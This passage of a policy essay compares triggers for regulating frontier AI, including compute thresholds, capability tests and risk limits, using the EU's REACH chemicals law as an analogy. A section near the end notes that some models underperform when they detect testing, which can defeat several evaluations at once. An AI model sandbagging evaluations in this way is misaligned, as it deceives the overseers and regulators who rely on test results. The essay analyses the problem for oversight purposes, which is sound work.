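Tonnage is a rough proxy for exposure, whereas training compute is a proxy for hazard, so REACH doesn't support any particular FLOP threshold, but its experience with easily measured proxies is still useful. Rudén and Hansson (2009), in *Registration, Evaluation, and Authorization of Chemicals (REACH) Is but the First Step*, point out that a very toxic chemical made in small amounts can do more damage than a milder one made in bulk. Below 1,000 tonnes, the tests that REACH requires aren't enough to classify a chemical as a carcinogen. The law also counts tonnes per company, so ten companies could each make 900 tonnes of the same substance, 9,000 tonnes in all, without any of them reaching the 1,000-tonne top band.

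Botham and colleagues found that by 2023 only 19% of registered substances were in the tonnage band whose tests cover every type of health concern, while 39% were in the lowest band, whose tests provide little or no information on the effects of long-term exposure or on harm to unborn children. They say the tonnage rules may have left some of the other 81% without a proper evaluation, but warn against assuming this of all of them.

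As a partial remedy, REACH requires companies to run the lowest band's toxicity tests on an older chemical if its structure suggests that it causes cancer or builds up in the body. Otherwise, they need to report only its physical properties, such as melting point. A compute-based law could likewise cover a small model because of its training data.

Enforcement has been another weakness. *The “EU chemicals strategy for sustainability” questions regulatory toxicology* describes missing company data as one of the biggest obstacles to finding dangerous chemicals, and attributes the problem more to poor monitoring than to the rules. In 2019 the EU planned to raise the minimum share of registrations that officials check from 5% to 20% in each band, according to the European Commission's *Chemicals* (2019). In 2024 the EU's chemicals agency made 313 checks and sent companies 208 decisions demanding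 more data, according to JD Supra's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers*. The agency chose registrations that looked incomplete, so the average registration is probably better than these figures suggest.

### Comparing the triggers

Compute is one of several possible triggers for duties on AI. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, suggest judging each trigger by when a developer can know it, how easily anyone can measure it and whether outsiders can check it. Outside checks matter because a company that alone decides whether a law applies to it may decide that it doesn't. The report cites an earlier New York law on AI that seems to have had this problem. A trigger also has to stay current as the technology changes.

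| Trigger | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | Does it stay current? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount of compute | Yes | Partly, through data-centre records | No, because methods improve |
| Compute relative to the largest run | Roughly, because rivals keep their figures secret | Only with every leading developer's figures | Yes for the leaders, no for a fixed danger |
| Performance relative to the best models | No, only as a forecast | Yes, once they can use the model | Yes |
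| Tested dangerous capability | No | Yes, with access to the model without its safeguards | Yes, if testers keep replacing easy tests |
| Expected harm | No | Barely, because it rests on disputed assumptions | Yes, if someone redoes the estimate |
| Developer's revenue or spending | Yes | Yes, from audited accounts | Mostly, but it doesn't measure hazard |

Only compute and the developer's finances can be firmly established before training starts, so any duty that applies during training, such as guarding the model against theft, has to depend on one of them or on a forecast.

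The developer's finances are a poor guide to hazard. Bommasani and colleagues warn against ordinary measures of company size, because a small company such as DeepSeek can build an influential model, while a huge company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. Revenue is a better guide to who can afford to comply with a duty. REACH uses tonnage partly for this reason, since sales of a low-volume product can't cover the cost of years of animal studies.

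Bommasani and colleagues also advise against using training compute alone, and say it may work best as a first filter. Governor Newsom requested their report in 2024. Three months after it came out, California enacted SB 53, which defines frontier models by training compute alone.

A trigger based on performance relative to the best models still works as methods improve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. This would include the leading downloadable models, which trail by about four months on average and are often trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. It would leave out a specialised biological model with poor general scores, so the paper suggests adding separate thresholds for particular dangers.

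Models' capabilities can also change a lot within a year. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished AISI's small test network in ten attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the institute's hardest network every time. Both models appeared within the same year, so the definition would put them in one class. The definition is a reasonable way to choose which companies auditors should visit, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is.

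*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in late 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56 on average). Their ratings varied most on whether any threshold should use training compute. Private-sector respondents leaned slightly against using compute to pick systems for closer examination (−0.17), while the rest favoured it (0.79). The private-sector group may have had as few as 12 members, because its published averages are all multiples of a twelfth.

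### From acceptable risk to tested capability

These triggers can be combined, because different decisions need different ones. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, would use compute to choose which models to examine and to justify a few early precautions. They would then use tested capabilities to decide whether a developer must add safeguards or pause. Ideally, they would base that decision on a *risk threshold*, a limit on the probability and severity of harm, but they think risk estimates are still too unreliable to settle it.

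Other industries do use such limits. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators call a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

For now, Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one group a year tries to make a biological weapon and has a 0.05% chance of succeeding. If society will accept an added risk of 0.1% a year, a model can be allowed to triple that chance to 0.15%. If the model helps equally with three steps, the capability threshold is a 1.44-fold increase in the chance of success at each step (1.44³ ≈ 3), which researchers can test for in a laboratory.

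The 2025 trial with novices shows how hard the test would be. Its estimate for a typical task was 1.4, just inside the limit, but the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62. At the upper end, three steps would make success 18 times as likely, and the added risk would be more than eight times what society had accepted. At the lower end, the model would make an attack less likely to succeed. A risk threshold can therefore help people decide what to measure and how precisely, even when nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it.

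Setting limits in terms of risk also makes dangers comparable. Without a common unit, a company might unknowingly accept far more risk from hacking than from biology. Koessler and colleagues complain that companies mostly ask whether a capability could lead to disaster and neglect how likely that is. But a company facing a strict limit has a reason to produce low risk estimates.

Some people want to regulate by risk directly. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that the best system in principle would be a maximum risk level enforced by independent assessors. Their example is a limit of 1% a month on existential risk (roughly, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future). That compounds to about 11% over a year, so it matters a lot who sets the limit. Lifland and colleagues admit that such assessments are subjective and would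 take time to prepare.

### The decision on Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview to the general public because of the model's hacking ability, but gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic based this decision on what the model could do, rather than on size, as OpenAI had when it held back GPT-2.

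Scale would have been a poor basis for this decision. If Mythos Preview was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, as Vladimir Nesov guesses, then it exceeded the American compute threshold, as did Grok 3, which came out 14 months earlier and went on general sale. The threshold can show that both models deserve testing, but it can't distinguish between them.

Results from AISI and Epoch AI mostly support Anthropic's judgement, though the support is clearer for exploiting flaws than for finding them. Limiting access also addressed the larger part of the risk, if the July 2026 risk model is right that access affects risk far more than the gap between one leading model and the next.

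The head start was temporary, since rivals catch up within months, and organisations that Anthropic hadn't selected went without the best tool for finding their own flaws. Anthropic also made the decision itself. In the expert survey, the second most popular statement was that conflicts of interest can affect how people set thresholds (1.54). A company loses sales by withholding a model but gets publicity from calling it too powerful to sell. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to see the confidential evidence behind such claims.

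They would also have auditors look at how companies use models internally, since a model can do harm before anyone releases it, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. Lifland and colleagues propose letting companies automate their AI research only with models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. An inspector would need to check when the model finished training and how the company used it, but wouldn't have to measure its compute or abilities.

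### Releasing the weights

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter or withdraw the model when something goes wrong. Once it publishes the weights (the model's trained parameters), other people have copies, and they can remove the safeguards and train the model further. The developer can't undo a mistaken release, so the decision to publish weights needs a wider safety margin.

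A rough calculation shows how much stronger the evidence of safety should be for publishing a model's weights than for offering the model through the developer's servers. Suppose the tests missed a dangerous ability that causes $100 million of harm for every month attackers can use it. On the developer's servers, someone notices after two months and the developer withdraws the model, so the harm is $200 million. With published weights, the harm continues for three years, until society has adapted, and totals $3.6 billion. If either kind of release brings $100 million of benefits, release through the servers is worthwhile as long as the probability of such a miss is below 50%, while publishing the weights is worthwhile only if it is below about 3%.

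Open release may well bring larger benefits, because researchers can study the model and small companies can build on it without depending on a supplier. If the benefits were three times as large, the limit would rise to about 8%, still much stricter than 50%. Pesticide assessors follow similar reasoning about severe harm when they use 500 alongside 100.

The wider margin also has to cover changes other people make to the model after release. A developer can test for this by making such changes first. Before publishing its gpt-oss model, OpenAI studied how far fine-tuning could increase certain dangerous abilities, and outside reviewers criticised drafts of its risk assessment, according to Brundage and colleagues. A regulator could require that a model stay below the capability threshold even after this kind of fine-tuning.

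The best argument against a strict rule for open models is that publishing one adds little hazard if attackers can already download an equally capable model for free. The margin should therefore apply to what the new model adds. Developers can also host a model on their own servers and spend months watching how people use it before publishing the weights, much as OpenAI did with the full GPT-2. Private-sector experts leaned against separate thresholds for open models (−0.42), while the other experts leaned towards them (0.52).

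### One model, two stages

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, under a law whose first stage starts at 10^25 FLOP. Before training, the developer notifies the regulator and protects the weights against theft. It has no other duties yet, because nobody knows what the model will be able to do.

After training, independent testers switch off the model's safeguards, give it good tools and compare its results with levels the regulator set in advance.

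| Test | Level set in advance | Result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take over a small company's network | 10% of runs | 4 of 30 runs (13%) | Filter hacking requests; unfiltered access only for vetted defenders |
| The same, after hostile fine-tuning | 10% of runs | 12 of 30 runs (40%) | No release of weights |
| Help novices with laboratory steps | 1.44 times the success without AI | 1.1 times, and at most 1.3 | No further duty |

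The developer adds the filters, and the testers try to bypass them. If the testers rarely succeed, the model goes on general sale. The developer of a 3 × 10^26 FLOP model that stayed below every level would have no duties beyond the first stage, although that model used more than seven times as much compute as the filtered one.

The regulator has to decide how to treat a model that fails every run. After 20 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, and after 30 it could be as high as 9.5% (both with 95% confidence). If the law requires this upper bound to be below 10%, the developer has a reason to pay for 30 runs instead of 20. The benchmark dose gives chemical companies the same incentive to run larger studies.

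One round of tests isn't enough, because better tools can make the same model more capable. The surveyed experts favoured checking at regular intervals (1.41) and whenever a new version comes out (1.30). REACH similarly requires a company whose production reaches the next quantity band to tell the agency immediately what further information the company needs.

Most models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP would fall outside both stages. The random sampling described earlier would cover some of them, and a lower threshold for models trained on biological data would cover others.

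### Abilities that tests miss

The main objection to relying on tests is that they can miss abilities. Testers may give up before they find the right prompt or tool, or may never think of the danger that matters. Some models also perform below their ability when there are signs that they are being tested. A compute threshold at least avoids this last problem, because the number of operations used to train a model doesn't depend on how it behaves in a test.

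Compute also misses hazardous models, including some at the frontier, and doesn't indicate which danger to guard against. Testers can reduce their own errors by fine-tuning the model to bring out its abilities, spending as much on each attempt as a serious attacker would, and setting the level that triggers duties below the level that worries them. Koessler and colleagues would still keep some precautions that depend on compute alone. A regulator could go further and keep stricter precautions on a model much larger than any that testers have examined, until good evidence shows that it doesn't need them.

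Using several tests works best against ordinary oversights. If each of five tests has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability and their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.03%. If the tests fail together, because the model detects all five and underperforms, the chance is still 20%, and more tests of the same kind won't help. Testers then need other evidence, such as measurements inside the model or records of its use by a small group before wider release.

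Finding enough testers would also be difficult. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialised organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff in total. If Kumar and Manning's forecast is right, under a threshold of 10^25 they could receive more than 100 models by the end of 2028, and each would need new tests as it changed. REACH created a similar problem by demanding more information than officials could check. A regulator short of testers may do better to examine fewer models thoroughly, starting with those closest to the frontier and those whose developers plan to publish the weights.
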